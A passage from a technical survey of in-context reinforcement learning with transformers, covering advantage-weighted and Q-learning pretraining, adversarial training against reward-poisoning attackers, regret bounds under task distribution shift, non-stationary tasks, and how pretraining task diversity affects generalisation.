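where $\pi^b_\tau$ is the collector's policy. Suppose a news site showed three headlines equally often, with click rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Their advantages are −0.3, 0 and 0.3. With $\eta = 0.1$, the trained model would choose the third headline 95% of the time. With $\eta = 1$, it would do so only 44% of the time. If the site had never shown the third headline, its probability would be zero for every value of $\eta$.

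In practice nobody knows the advantages, and the records may not show which histories come from the same task. DIT therefore trains a second transformer to estimate the advantages from each history. Dong and colleagues prove that the weighted policy improves on the collector's if the advantages are small enough. In their bandit experiments, DIT matched Thompson sampling. On two navigation and two continuous control problems, it was comparable to DPT in many settings despite having no optimal labels.

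DIT scores an action by assuming the collector would choose the next ones, so it can undervalue a good plan. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 2 at once or go through a door. Behind the door, one action gives a reward of 10 and the other gives nothing, and the collector picks the right one only 10% of the time. Going through the door is then worth 1 on average, so DIT favours taking the 2, even though an agent that chose correctly behind the door would get 10.

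Q-learning removes this dependence by assuming the best action at every later step. Lin, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Data to Strong Policy*, use it to pretrain a transformer that estimates $Q_\theta(s, a, D)$, the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, given the prompt. Training minimises the squared difference between this estimate and a target built from the next step:

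$$\left( Q_\theta(s_t, a_t, D_{t-1}) - \left[ r_t + \max_{a'} Q_\theta(s_{t+1}, a', D_t) \right] \right)^2$$

The recorded action is now only an input, so the model is not trained to copy it. The highest value behind the door is 10, so going through the door also gets a value of 10, provided the data include some cases of each action. In deployment, the agent always takes the action with the highest estimated value.

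On random data, these Q-targets gave large gains over predicting the recorded actions across three kinds of transformer-style network. Predicting recorded actions only imitates the collector, so DPT with optimal labels would be a much stronger baseline on the same prompts.

Q-targets still depend on which actions the data cover. For general MDPs, the part of Lin, Xiong and colleagues' error bound that comes from limited data has the form

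$$\widetilde{O}\!\left( \sqrt{L}\; T^2\, n^{-1/4} \right)$$

for $n$ histories of $T$ steps. The coverage parameter $L$ is the inverse of the lowest probability that the collector gives to any relevant combination of history and action. Halving this term takes 16 times as many histories. $L$ itself can be enormous, because a history includes every earlier action. If the collector picks uniformly among five arms, any particular sequence of ten actions has a probability of at most $5^{-10}$, so $\sqrt{L}$ is at least 3,125. The quality of the collector's actions doesn't enter into $L$, so an expert who always acts the same way can leave worse gaps than a random policy.

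The maximum in the target runs over all actions, including those missing from the data. The network can only extrapolate the values of these missing actions, and the maximum selects estimates that are too high. Lin, Xiong and colleagues measured this overestimation directly. Their main method does not penalise actions with little support in the data, unlike LCB, which penalises rarely pulled arms.

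### Rewards altered by an attacker

All these methods assume that the recorded rewards are correct. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2025) studies an attacker who changes them during deployment. The agent chooses its own actions but reads a false reward in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of steps, while its performance is still measured by the true rewards. An ordinary reinforcement-learning policy would be unaffected because it stops learning once training ends, but an in-context agent keeps learning from its prompt, which now contains false rewards. Compliance doesn't protect the agent because the attack corrupts the rewards rather than the choice of actions.

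In the main bandit experiments, the attacker adds a fixed amount to each arm's reward in 40% of steps. The attacker incurs a penalty if the overall size of these changes exceeds a budget $B$. With $B = 3$, an attacker who uses the whole budget against the best arm lowers its average reward by $0.4 \times 3 = 1.2$. The true means all lie between 0 and 1, so the best arm then looks like the worst.

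But the genuine rewards have a standard deviation of only 0.3, so the false ones stand out clearly. An agent that expects this kind of attack could learn to discount them. Sasnauskas and colleagues train for this with AT-DPT, the adversarially trained DPT:

1. Pretrain DPT on clean data as usual.
2. Draw 200 tasks and give each its own attacker.
3. Let the agent act for 500 steps in each task while it reads the corrupted rewards.
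4. Train each attacker by reinforcement learning to reduce the agent's true reward.
5. Train the agent to predict the optimal action from the corrupted prompts, then repeat from step 3 with the same tasks and attackers.

They ran 20 rounds of this in the basic bandit. *Efficiently Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Generalization and Adaptation* describes a related approach that varies the training environments instead.

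The baselines included standard bandit algorithms and versions designed to withstand corrupted rewards, which Sasnauskas and colleagues tuned for this setting. The table gives the regret over 500 rounds. An agent choosing at random would have a regret of about 167.

| Agent | Attacker trained against AT-DPT | Attacker trained against Thompson sampling | Random attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
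| AT-DPT | 24.2 | 29.8 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| DPT | 63.6 | 62.0 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 106.3 | 94.3 | 34.2 | 8.7 |
| Robust Thompson sampling | 102.9 | 90.4 | 33.9 | 10.2 |
| UCB | 104.1 | 90.6 | 38.1 | 16.0 |
| Robust UCB | 86.0 | 82.0 | 31.8 | 15.8 |

The attackers in the first column come from separate training runs, so AT-DPT had not trained against them. Its regret under these attacks was less than half that of any other agent. Robust UCB does poorly partly because it drops the highest and lowest 40% of each arm's rewards. If the attacker has lowered 40% of an arm's rewards, trimming removes the altered rewards along with the highest two thirds of the genuine ones. The average of the remaining rewards is about 0.33 too low, twice the typical gap between the best and second-best arms.

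The difference was even larger in linear bandits. AT-DPT's regret was 2.5 under attack, compared with 70 for DPT and 37 for a robust version of UCB designed for linear bandits. Oddly, AT-DPT did slightly worse without an attack, with a regret of 3.9. This may be because the attackers' changes help reveal the best arm. Each attacker learns to mislead the agent in a single task, so its changes depend on which arm is best, and an agent trained against many such attackers can use those changes as evidence of which arm to choose.

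This would also explain why random attacks, which carry no such clue, remove AT-DPT's advantage. In the table, AT-DPT has the highest regret of the six agents under random attack, though not by much. Training on random attacks also protects less against learned attacks than training on learned attacks does. With 20% of steps poisoned, a version trained on random attacks had a regret of about 24 under learned attacks, compared with 17 to 19 for AT-DPT and about 34 for DPT.

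### Stronger attackers and larger problems

AT-DPT performed reasonably well when the attacker's budget was larger than in training. Trained with $B = 1$, it had a regret of 28.5 against a learned attacker with $B = 3$ and 34.9 with $B = 5$, compared with 63.5 and 58.7 for DPT. Against random attacks with $B = 5$, however, AT-DPT's regret rose to 69.8, while robust UCB's was 41.9.

An attacker that adapts to the agent's past behaviour is a greater threat. Sasnauskas and colleagues built one from the same kind of transformer as the agent. It raised the regret of the standard AT-DPT from 22.8 to 88.1, about the same as for Thompson sampling. Training against adaptive attackers lowered the regret to 37.1, but raised it from 13.8 to 21.3 when there was no attack. A designer has to guess which attacks are likely, much as one choosing between DPT and DPT-Exp has to guess who will collect the prompts.

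The protection also lowers reward in MDPs when there is no attack. In a 5 by 5 Dark Room with two goals, one worth twice as much as the other, attackers trained against plain DPT cut its reward from 306.8 to 143.5. AT-DPT earned 267.5 under the same attacks and 267.4 without any, about 13% less than DPT earned without attacks.

AT-DPT depends on good labels as much as DPT does. When Sasnauskas and colleagues replaced 30% of the optimal actions in the bandit labels with the second-best arm, regret rose from 13.0 to 25.9 without an attack and from 24.2 to 41.2 with one. Copying the flawed labels exactly would have increased regret by about 25 over 500 rounds, so the network learned only part of the error.

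## How much is lost when the test tasks differ from the pretraining tasks?

If pretraining gave a task a low probability, the agent needs more evidence before it acts well in it, even when its prompt is familiar and accurate. There is a theoretical bound on this loss for the ideal DPT, but it holds only if pretraining gave every test task a nonzero probability. Most experiments have not met that condition, and the agents have often done well anyway.

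### The coverage constant

The task coverage constant $C$ is the largest ratio of a task's probability at test time to its probability in pretraining. In their Corollary 6.2, Lee and colleagues prove that the bound on the ideal DPT's expected regret grows by at most this factor. The argument takes two lines:

$$\int \mathcal{T}_{test}(\tau)\, \mathrm{Reg}_\tau \, d\tau \;\le\; C \int \mathcal{T}_{pre}(\tau)\, \mathrm{Reg}_\tau \, d\tau$$

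$$\le\; \widetilde{O}\!\left( C\, H^{3/2} S \sqrt{AK} \right)$$

Replacing each test probability with $C$ times the pretraining probability cannot lower the total, because regret is never negative. The rest is a known regret bound for posterior sampling over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, with $S$ states and $A$ actions. The notation $\widetilde{O}$ omits constant and logarithmic factors.

The bound on average regret per episode still shrinks as $1/\sqrt{K}$, so the agent keeps learning. Offsetting the factor $C$ takes $C^2$ times as many episodes, or 25 times as many for $C = 5$.

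A small bandit example shows that the loss can be this large. Arm 1 always gives a reward of 0.5. Arm 2 gives 1 in task B, which made up 2% of pretraining, and 0 in task A, which made up the rest. Pulling arm 1 reveals nothing about the task, so a posterior sampler tries arm 2 with probability 0.02 per round until it has pulled it once. In task B, it pulls arm 1 an average of 49 times first, for a regret of 24.5. In task A, its only regret is 0.5, from its single trial of arm 2. Its average regret over the pretraining tasks is 0.98. If every test task is B, then $C = 50$ and the first line of the proof bounds the regret by 49, twice the actual 24.5.

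In other cases $C$ exaggerates the danger. Suppose the mean rewards of five arms were uniform between 0 and 1 in pretraining but are uniform between 0.5 and 1 at test time. The density doubles for each arm, so $C = 2^5 = 32$. But choosing the wrong arm now loses at most 0.5 in expected reward per round, compared with almost 1 in pretraining.

The bound gives no guarantee for the held-out goals in Dark Room. Each of the 20 has a probability of 0.05 in the test and 0 in pretraining, so $C$ is infinite. $C$ would have been 5 if all 100 goals had been equally likely in pretraining, and 100 if 1% of the pretraining tasks had been split evenly among the held-out goals.

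Lee and colleagues picked the 80 training goals at random, so all 100 goals could be treated as belonging to one distribution. Even then, the theorem assumes a model that fits the pretraining distribution exactly, and data from 80 goals do not by themselves determine what a model should do for the other 20.

### What DPT did beyond the bound

Lee and colleagues also tested DPT on other tasks that had zero probability in pretraining. In bandits, they changed the standard deviation of the reward noise, which was always 0.3 in pretraining, and DPT was about as robust to the change as Thompson sampling. They also replaced the Gaussian rewards with Bernoulli rewards, and DPT still performed strongly, both offline and online.

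These changes don't affect the best rule for a long prompt, which is to choose the arm with the highest average reward, but they do change how much the agent should trust a short prompt. A Bernoulli arm with a mean of 0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.5, so an agent that assumes 0.3 gives each reward the weight of $(0.5/0.3)^2 \approx 2.8$ rewards. With a mean of 0.1 or 0.9, the standard deviation is exactly 0.3. The agent will therefore be moderately overconfident about some arms.

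Another test changed the dynamics of Dark Room by randomly permuting the effects of the five actions, while the goal stayed in one corner. Given 100 offline samples, DPT found the optimal policy for all 20 held-out permutations, with a return of 83. There are 120 permutations in total, and any single pairing of an action with an effect, such as the third action moving the agent left, occurs in 24 of them. If the other 100 permutations were all used for training, every pairing appeared in at least four of them, so DPT had to recombine familiar pairings. A random prompt also contains about 20 examples of each action's effect.

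On the held-out goals, DPT earned a return of 61.5 from random prompts, about two thirds of the roughly 91 that an agent would earn if told the location of an average goal. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, because some random prompts contain no visit to the goal. Online, DPT solved the held-out tasks faster than AD and finished with a higher return than RL², a recurrent network trained by reinforcement learning to adapt over several episodes. PPO, which started from scratch on each task, made no significant progress in 40 episodes.

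The held-out goals were close to the training goals. A held-out square away from the walls had only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of having no training goal among its four neighbours. Data from the held-out goals also served as the validation set. If Lee and colleagues used it to choose settings or decide when to stop training, the result may be slightly optimistic. But performance barely changed with network size, so such choices probably mattered little.

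The theorem can't explain DPT's success on new goals because it ignores how similar tasks are, treating adjacent goals as no more alike than goals in opposite corners. A network that reads coordinates can learn to walk to wherever the reward appeared. On the training goals, this rule gives the same actions as a memorised list of 80 destinations, so the training loss doesn't favour either. They differ only on new goals, where DPT's behaviour fits the rule. Something about the network, its training or the variety of the tasks must have led it to learn the rule, and none of these factors appears in $C$.

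### Thompson sampling with the wrong prior

*Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) gives a different bound, which compares an agent that has the correct prior with one that has a wrong prior on the same tasks. The error in the prior is measured by its total variation distance (TV) from the true task distribution. TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of tasks. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

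Let $V_T$ be the expected total reward of Thompson sampling over $T$ rounds, and let $B$ be the largest possible gap between the best and worst arms' mean rewards. Then

$$\left| V_T(\text{correct prior}) - V_T(\text{wrong prior}) \right| \le 2\,T^2 \cdot \mathrm{TV} \cdot B$$

The proof follows the two agents until they diverge:

1. Given the same history, their action probabilities differ by no more than their posteriors do.
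2. Averaged over histories, the posteriors differ by at most 2 TV in each round, however long the agents have been running.
3. Over $T$ rounds, the probability that the agents ever choose differently is therefore at most $2T \cdot \mathrm{TV}$.
4. If they do, the difference can cost up to $B$ in each of the $T$ rounds.

The loss can grow with the square of $T$, as the upper bound allows. Simchowitz and colleagues construct bandits with many more arms than rounds in which an agent with a slightly wrong prior loses about $T^2 \cdot \mathrm{TV}/2$ in reward. The upper bound extends almost unchanged to tasks with states, even if the agent observes them only partly.

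Since no agent can lose more than $TB$ in total, the bound is informative only if TV is below $1/(2T)$. For 500 rounds, TV must be below 0.001. The table compares the two measures on several shifts.

| Pretraining tasks | Test tasks | $C$ | TV | Rounds for which the TV bound is informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third headline best in 4% of tasks | Third headline best in a third of tasks | 8.3 | 0.29 | 1 |
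| Five arms with means between 0 and 1 | Five arms with means between 0.5 and 1 | 32 | 0.97 | None |
| All 100 Dark Room goals | 20 of these goals | 5 | 0.80 | None |
| 80 Dark Room goals | The other 20 goals | Infinite | 1 | None |
| Any distribution | The same, but 1% of tasks are new | Infinite | 0.01 | Up to 49 |

The constant $C$ multiplies the regret, so its bound remains useful over long runs, but $C$ is infinite if even one possible test task is missing from pretraining. The TV bound adds a fixed loss and still works when a few tasks are missing, but it soon becomes useless as the run gets longer. With 1% new tasks, ten rounds and $B = 1$, the added loss is at most 2 out of a possible 10. Neither bound covers the held-out goals in Dark Room.

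Given enough rounds, a Bayesian agent should recover from any prior that gives the true task some probability (the "grain of truth" condition). Simchowitz and colleagues point out that this helps little on a news site whose visitors leave after a few recommendations. In the two-arm example, the agent in task B loses an average of 4.5 over its first ten rounds, close to the 5 it would lose if it never tried arm 2.

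They also tested which errors in the prior matter. Their bandit had six arms and ten rounds, with two groups of three arms whose mean rewards tended to rise and fall together. Agents that estimated the prior from earlier tasks soon outperformed a version of Thompson sampling whose prior treated the arms as independent, with means centred on zero. An agent that estimated both the average means and their correlations from 5,000 tasks performed nearly as well as one with the true prior, whereas an agent that estimated only the average means levelled off well below that. A pretraining set can therefore have the right average reward for every arm and still mislead an agent about what one arm's reward implies for another.

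Estimating the prior accurately enough for a long run takes many tasks. In the two families of bandits analysed, the number of tasks needed grows as $1/\mathrm{TV}^2$. To keep the bound on the loss constant as the number of rounds $T$ grows, TV must shrink as $1/T^2$, so doubling $T$ requires 16 times as many tasks.

### When the usual winners become losers

Laskin and colleagues directly tested a misleading prior by reversing which arms were usually good in their ten-armed bandit of 100 pulls. The rewards favoured odd-numbered arms in 95% of training tasks and even-numbered arms in 95% of test tasks.

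On the reversed tasks, AD did nearly as well as UCB, which has no prior that could be wrong. RL² failed on these tasks, although it had learned reliably on tasks from the training distribution, and replacing its recurrent network with a transformer generally did not help. Expert distillation also failed, but it was already unreliable on tasks from the training distribution.

If the arms within each group are equally likely to be best, $C$ is $0.19/0.01 = 19$. A posterior sampler with the training prior would choose the best arm on its first pull in 18.1% of training tasks but only 1.9% of test tasks, compared with 10% for random choice. An ideally trained DPT would also have this problem, because predicting the best arm accurately requires it to learn that odd arms are usually better.

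AD's targets give it no incentive to learn which arms are usually good, because the source algorithm, UCB, computes its next action from the history alone. Changing the task distribution changes how often AD sees each history, but not the correct continuation. The drawback is that AD cannot benefit from a correct prior unless the source algorithm does.

### Noisier markets and different demand

Wang and colleagues tested their transformer under a smaller shift in the pricing problem. They pretrained it with a demand noise variance of 0.2 and tested it with variances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which correspond to standard deviations of 0.32, 0.45 and 0.55. The transformer had lower regret than all the benchmarks at every level. Regret rose with the noise for both the transformer and the benchmarks, which suggests that the tasks had simply become harder.

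The transformer learned about typical demand in pretraining. The benchmarks, which included Thompson sampling and algorithms designed for pricing, started without this information. Only the noise changed in the test, so the information stayed correct. The experiment shows that a moderate change in noise does not cancel the transformer's advantage, but it does not test what happens when the information about demand is wrong.

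Wang and colleagues tested this more directly. They pretrained a model on two equally common types of demand, one linear in market conditions and one with a squared form, and then tested it on each type alone, which gives $C = 2$ and a TV of 0.5. In both pricing and the newsvendor problem, the transformer beat benchmarks that assumed linear demand on both types, including the linear type, where that assumption was correct. The model therefore did well even though each type was twice as common in its test as in pretraining. Both types were in its training data, though, so the experiment does not show how it would handle a third.

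### Training on calm data and testing on noisy data

A larger change in noise does harm DPT, at least when its training data is also narrow. Yang and Chen (2025), in *In-Context Curiosity*, trained it on bandits with three arms, using two datasets:

| | Ideal data | Tricky data |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the best arm when choosing actions | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Variance of rewards in training | 0.1 to 1.0 | 0.1 |
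| Variance of rewards in the tests | 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 |

They compared DPT with their Prediction-Powered Transformer (PPT), which adds a second network that predicts every arm's mean reward. PPT's policy network reads these predictions and trains on the loss

$$-\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid D) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid D)\, \left(\hat\mu_a - \mu_a\right)^2$$

where $\hat\mu_a$ is the predicted mean of arm $a$ and $\mu_a$ is the true one. The second term is a curiosity bonus for choosing arms that the predictor gets wrong. Suppose $\lambda$ is 200 and the prediction for an arm is off by 0.3. Moving 0.1 of the probability to that arm then lowers the loss by 1.8, while reducing the best arm's probability from 0.9 to 0.8 raises it by only 0.12. Once the error has fallen to 0.01, the same move lowers the loss by just 0.002.

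As the test variance rose, PPT's regret increased more slowly than DPT's. The difference was small with the ideal data and much larger with the tricky data. At variances of 0.5 and above, PPT's advantage gradually disappeared. With $\lambda = 0$, PPT behaved much like DPT, so the benefit seems to come from the bonus and not from the extra network. Very large values of $\lambda$ made training unstable.

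With the ideal data, all the test variances lie within the training range, so much of the rise in regret probably reflects harder tasks. With the tricky data, the tests are noisier than anything in training, and the training prompts also break compliance, because the collector knew the best arm and picked it about 87% of the time. It picked each of the other arms about 7% of the time, so each pull in such a prompt gives $\ln 13 \approx 2.6$ nats of evidence that the pulled arm is best.

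The gap between the two best arms averages 0.25. A single reward provides about 0.31 nats of evidence for detecting this gap at the training variance of 0.1, but only 0.035 nats at the highest test variance of 0.9. If DPT treats its own pulls like the collector's, one pull outweighs about 8 average rewards at the training variance and about 74 at the highest test variance. The noise would then make self-delusion much harder to correct. Yang and Chen did not vary expert bias and training variance separately, so their results can't show how much of the loss came from the tasks alone.

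PPT also needs the true mean rewards during training, although averages estimated from each episode worked about as well. If its two networks are the same size, PPT takes about twice as much compute as DPT to train and deploy. Yang and Chen present PPT as a way to reduce bias from the dataset, and suggest that modelling the posterior's uncertainty at each step would be the more principled solution.

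### When the task changes during deployment

So far, each test task has stayed the same throughout the prompt. If the task changes partway through, the prompt mixes current and outdated evidence. Run and Ding (2026) survey this problem in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* and point out that more history usually helps in a fixed task, but after a change it can keep the agent following a policy that no longer works.

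Suppose a news site has shown its third headline to 100 readers, 80 of whom clicked, and its second headline to 10, of whom 5 clicked. The story then develops, and the third headline's click rate drops to 0.2. An agent that compares average rewards will keep showing it until

$$\frac{80 + 0.2\,m}{100 + m} < 0.5$$

which takes more than $m = 100$ further readers and costs about 30 clicks. With 1,000 earlier readers and the same click rate, it would take 1,000 more. The delay grows in proportion to the agent's past success.

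Lee and colleagues' basic bandit model is poorly suited to detecting a change in the task. They shuffled its training prompts, since order carries no information when the task is fixed, so training gave the model no incentive to weight recent rewards more heavily. In Dark Room, if the goal moves, the prompt can contain rewarded visits to the old goal square followed by unrewarded ones. No single pretraining task could have produced both, so the posterior is undefined and the network has to extrapolate.

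Discarding old entries shortens the delay. If the agent on the news site kept only its last 20 showings, all of the third headline, that headline's average would fall below 0.5 after just over 10 readers. But the agent would then have no record of the other two headlines and would have to rely on its prior to choose between them. Wang and colleagues introduced their window of recent rounds to handle longer runs, but it would also shorten the delay and drop the records of options the agent hadn't chosen recently.

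Age is in any case a poor guide to which entries to drop. Run and Ding call an entry $c$ valid if the agent makes better decisions in the current environment with it than without it. Its value at time $t$ is

$$\nu_t(c) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, Q_t(D_t) - Q_t(D_t \setminus \{c\}) \,\right]$$

where $Q_t(D)$ is the future reward the agent can expect under current conditions if it acts on prompt $D$. A negative value means that the entry is misleading. An old entry can become valid again if earlier conditions return, while a recent success can be worthless if the rewards have just changed. The agent can't compute this value directly, because it would need to know the current task.

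Which part of an entry is still useful depends on what changed. If the goal moves, the old rewards are wrong, but the record of where each action led is still correct. Lee and colleagues tested DPT with prompts from the wrong tasks. They built a version of Dark Room with three possible tasks and pretrained DPT on expert demonstrations of two. They then tested it on the third task with a prompt that held demonstrations of only the other two. DPT combined parts of both routes into a new, optimal path. This is one illustrative case, and the task did not change while the agent was acting, but it shows that data from another task can still help.

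Two agents can have the same average return even if one recovers immediately after each task change while the other performs better between changes but fails badly after each one. Run and Ding therefore recommend reporting how quickly an agent recovers, how sensitive it is to outdated entries, and its dynamic regret, which compares its reward at each moment with that of the best policy for the current task.

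Designers could also switch the task partway through some pretraining prompts and label each query with the action that is optimal at that point. An ideal model trained this way would learn how often tasks change and discount old evidence accordingly. However, its prior over the rate of change can also be wrong. If tasks changed every 50 rounds in pretraining but every 500 in deployment, the agent would discount evidence that was still valid.

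## Why should broader pretraining help, and how broad must it be?

Lee and colleagues hoped that sufficiently diverse pretraining would make DPT robust, and there are two reasons to expect this. First, a broader set of pretraining tasks is more likely to include the kind of task the agent meets in deployment, so the agent's prior is more likely to give that task some weight. Second, with enough variety, learning a general procedure may be easier for the network than learning to recognise every known task, and a general procedure can also work on tasks that were not in the pretraining set.

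The benefit of broader coverage follows from Bayes' rule, but coverage can't explain DPT's success on the held-out goals in Dark Room, because those goals had no weight in the pretraining distribution. A general procedure learned in pretraining would explain it, but experiments are needed to determine whether training produces one.

### A little prior weight goes a long way

Suppose pretraining contains two families of two-armed bandits. In the common family, which makes up 99% of the tasks, arm 1 has a mean reward of 0.9 and arm 2 a mean of 0.6. In the rare family, arm 1 has a mean of 0.4, so arm 2 is better. If every test task comes from the rare family, the coverage constant $C$ is 100, and the bound on regret becomes 100 times larger.

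The actual loss is small. The prior odds against the rare family are 99 to 1, and it takes $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$ nats of evidence to overcome them. The agent begins by pulling arm 1, whose mean differs by 0.5 between the families. If the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.3, each pull provides on average

$$\frac{0.5^2}{2 \times 0.3^2} \approx 1.39 \text{ nats}$$

The odds are therefore even after about 3.3 pulls. After four typical pulls the evidence favours the rare family, and the agent has lost only $4 \times 0.2 = 0.8$ in reward. The same calculation for other prior weights gives:

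| Prior weight of the rare family | $C$ | Evidence needed for even odds | Average pulls of arm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.2 nats | 1.6 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 4.6 nats | 3.3 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 6.9 nats | 5.0 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 13.8 nats | 9.9 |
| 0 | Infinite | Infinite | Never enough |

The agent loses so little reward because pulling the arm it favours also reveals its mistake. In the earlier bandit, arm 1 always gave a reward of 0.5 and so revealed nothing. The agent pulled it 49 times on average, even though the prior weight of the right task was higher, at 2%. The logarithm of the prior weight is a good guide to the lost reward when evidence arrives whatever the agent does, but if the agent has to seek the evidence, the loss can be as large as we would expect from $C$.

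Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, prove a general form of the logarithmic cost. Let $\pi(\theta^*)$ be the pretraining density at the true task $\theta^*$, and let $D_\rho$ measure how differently another task $\theta$ would generate the data, per observation. After $T$ observations, the expected value of $D_\rho$ under the ideal model's posterior satisfies

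$$\mathbb{E}\left[ D_\rho(\theta \,\|\, \theta^*) \right] \le \frac{1+\rho}{(1-\rho)\,T} \log \frac{1}{\pi(\theta^*)} + O\!\left(\frac{\log T}{T}\right)$$

where $\rho$ is a constant between 0 and 1. If $\pi(\theta^*)$ is zero, the error no longer vanishes as the prompt grows. The theorem covers sequences that a task generates by itself, such as a series of noisy measurements, so it leaves out the cost of exploring.

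Real networks also have training error, and a shift in the tasks can magnify it. Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, separate the two effects for regression, where a model predicts a number $y$ from an input $x$ after reading examples of both. If the true average of $y$ never exceeds $R$ in size, the model's excess error on the test tasks is at most

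$$4R\sqrt{(\chi^2 + 1)\,\mathcal{E}} \;+\; 2\,\mathbb{E}_{test}\left[ (g_\pi - g_{true})^2 \right]$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is how far the trained model falls short of the ideal predictor $g_\pi$ on the pretraining tasks, and $g_{true}$ is the correct answer. The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ measures the shift between the two task distributions. If all the test tasks come from a family that made up 1% of pretraining, $\chi^2 + 1$ is 100, so the first term grows tenfold. But that term shrinks towards zero as the transformer and its training set grow, leaving only the ideal predictor's error, which the shift does not multiply. For functions of unknown smoothness, this predictor provably learns each task at the best possible rate, and so learns easy tasks faster. In these problems, designers can compensate for a shift with more pretraining, provided that pretraining gave the test tasks some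 weight.

### When does a network stop recognising tasks and start solving them?

If pretraining draws from a finite list of tasks, the model with the lowest pretraining loss behaves as if every task it meets is on that list. A network that can solve other tasks must therefore have fallen short of this optimum, so the argument that networks learn a general procedure depends on their falling short in a way that helps with tasks outside the list.

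Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested this with linear regression. Each task is a vector $w$ of eight numbers, and the prompt contains up to 16 examples with $y = w \cdot x$ plus noise. They drew $M$ vectors from a normal distribution, pretrained a transformer on those $M$ tasks alone, and tested it on fresh vectors from the same distribution. Two formulas describe what the network might learn:

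$$\hat{w}_{list} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i}, \qquad p_i = \exp\!\left( -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2} \sum_j \left( y_j - w^{(i)} \cdot x_j \right)^2 \right)$$

$$\hat{w}_{ridge} = \left( X^\top X + \sigma^2 I \right)^{-1} X^\top y$$

The upper formula averages the $M$ known tasks, weighting each by how well it fits the examples, and has the lowest possible pretraining loss. The lower formula is ridge regression, which solves for $w$ directly and is optimal for new vectors. The matrix $X$ and vector $y$ hold the examples, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance.

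With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer behaved like the first formula and did badly on fresh vectors. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more examples of each task made the network rely more on its list, while above the threshold they brought it closer to ridge regression, even though the list was still finite. In the main setting, a network trained on 32,768 tasks saw each of them about 3,900 times and still did not rely on the list.

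The threshold depends on the network as well as the tasks. More layers or wider embeddings raised it, and a smaller transformer crossed it at only about 2,900 tasks. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, lowered it considerably. With 1,024 tasks or fewer, the small network came closest to ridge regression partway through training and then moved away from it. A larger model trained for longer on the same small set of tasks may therefore get worse at new ones.

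### Spread matters as well as number

The fresh vectors in that experiment came from the same distribution as the training vectors, so pretraining could sample from every region of the task space. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, excluded a whole region from pretraining. Their tasks were vectors of length 1 in ten dimensions, and pretraining used only those within an angle $\phi$ of a fixed direction, with $\phi = 180°$ including every direction.

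When $\phi$ was below about 120°, the networks did well inside the training region and poorly outside it. Above 120°, they did about equally well everywhere, including almost directly opposite the centre of the region. With noisy examples, the change occurred at about 135°. The ideal Bayesian predictor could not perform equally well outside the region, because it can never output a vector that lies there.

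The missing region was smaller than the angles suggest. In ten dimensions, most directions are nearly perpendicular to any given one, so a region with $\phi = 120°$ contains about 94% of all directions, and one with $\phi = 135°$ contains over 99%. Training on half of all directions ($\phi = 90°$) was not enough. But the network did generalize across a real gap. With $\phi = 120°$, a test vector at 175° from the centre is 55° from the nearest training vector, whereas a held-out goal in Dark Room usually had a training goal on the next square.

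Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 networks with different combinations of $\phi$ and the number of tasks, from 4 to 2,048. Some networks failed on every new task, some solved only new tasks inside the training region, and some solved new tasks everywhere. The outcome depended on both $\phi$ and the number of tasks, so a designer can't simply make up for a lack of variety by adding more similar tasks.

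Adding more pretraining tasks can even increase test error. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) derives an exact formula for the test error of a simplified transformer on linear regression. In this setup, tasks can vary more in some directions than in others, and pretraining and test tasks can favour different directions. When the two were well aligned, adding distinct pretraining tasks steadily reduced the test error. When they were poorly aligned, the error could fall and then rise, or rise throughout.

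The paper compares its full measure of misalignment to a simpler one, the average diagonal entry of $C_{test}\, C_{train}^{-1}$, where the two matrices hold the variances of the tasks. Suppose pretraining tasks have a variance of 1.9 in one direction and 0.1 in another. If the test tasks have the same variances, the average is 1. If the test tasks vary in only one direction, with a variance of 2, the average is about 0.5 for the first direction and 10 for the second. With more pretraining tasks, the network learns more precisely that the second direction hardly matters, which is wrong for test tasks that vary only in that direction. The full measure also predicted the errors of ordinary nonlinear transformers. In the simplified model, pretraining on the exact distribution of the test tasks was not always best.

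These are all supervised problems, in which the model does not collect its own data, so the examples in its prompt stay informative even if it has misjudged the task. In Dark Room, an agent that recognised only the training goals might never collect the reward that would reveal a different one. The specific threshold values therefore don't transfer to reinforcement learning. Eighty training goals were enough for DPT, but only 100 tasks were possible. In MiniHack, where Raparthy and colleagues saw scores level off after eight training tasks, each task included thousands of levels, so it is unclear even what should count as one task.

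### Can a transformer carry out reinforcement learning on its prompt?

A network can learn a general procedure only if some setting of its weights would perform it. For reinforcement learning, theorists have found such settings, mostly for policy evaluation. This means estimating the value of each state, the total future reward that a fixed policy will collect from there, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. Temporal-difference (TD) learning starts from a guess and corrects it after every transition from a state $s$ to a next state $s'$ with reward $r$:

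$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha \left[ r + \gamma V(s') - V(s) \right]$$

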